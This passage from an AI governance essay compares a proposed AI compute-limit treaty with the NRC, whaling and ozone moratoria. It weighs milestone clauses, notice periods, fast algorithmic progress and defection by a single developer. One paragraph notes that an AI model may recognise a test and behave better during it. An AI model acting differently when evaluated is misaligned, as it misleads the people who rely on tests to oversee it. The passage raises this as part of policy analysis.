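AI is closer to the NRC case in this respect. The companies that want a higher limit employ many of the people who could meet the milestones, and can pay for the research. A technical milestone should therefore be easier to meet than California's, provided it doesn't depend on an outside body doing something difficult. A treaty that required both an alignment breakthrough and a new global AI project would have the same problem as California's, because researchers could make the breakthrough and then wait decades for governments to set up the project.

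The NRC also had a list of specific faults to correct, and a court could decide whether it had corrected them. The whaling commission had a deadline but no test, and nothing happened if it missed the deadline or ignored the result. A better clause might have let the new procedure set the catch limits once the scientific committee had approved it, unless three-quarters of members voted against it. Commercial whaling would then probably have resumed in the 1990s.

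It is less clear that a compute treaty should copy that clause, because automatic increases would make it easier to raise the limit by mistake. The whaling rule frustrates the scientists, but it may suit AI better than it suits whaling, where a mistake in either direction is tolerable. If the whaling ban lasts too long, some people lose income and whale meat, and if it ends too soon, members can restore it while there are still whales to protect. If governments wrongly allow a dangerous AI model, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

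These cases are limited evidence because they are few and differ in many ways. The NRC's condition may have been met mainly because it was the easiest to meet.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is how fast AI training methods improve. Twelve years passed between the whaling vote and the commission's acceptance of the scientists' procedure, and a catch limit of zero protected whales just as well at the end of that period as at the beginning. A compute limit would lose much of its effect over such a delay. If training methods improve threefold a year, after twelve years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 5 × 10^29 today, or about 500 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Even the NRC's two-year delay, which was easily manageable for spent fuel, would allow a ninefold gain, or a hundredfold one if methods improve tenfold a year.

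Finke makes a similar point about ozone, which was disappearing slowly and at a fairly steady rate, whereas AI capabilities grow exponentially. Following the Vienna Convention's order of research first and restrictions later would therefore be risky for AI.

Notice periods are more dangerous for AI than for whaling. Whalers had about three years between the moratorium vote and the first season with zero catch limits. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued through a three-year notice period, AI companies could train models with 125 times as much compute before the limit took effect, and the approaching limit would give them a good reason to hurry.

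The evidence also differs in kind, because an AI model may recognise a test and behave better as a result. Whales are difficult to count, but being surveyed doesn't change their behaviour, and a fuel rod doesn't leak less during an inspection. The whaling scientists could test their procedure against a hundred years of simulated mistakes because they roughly understood how whale populations grow. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system's aims change as it becomes more capable.

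Finally, the other moratoria could still work if a few countries ignored them. Norway's whalers take a few hundred minke whales in a typical year, from a population of more than 100,000, and the hunt doesn't undo the protection of whales elsewhere. By contrast, a single developer outside a compute limit could build the model the limit was supposed to prevent.
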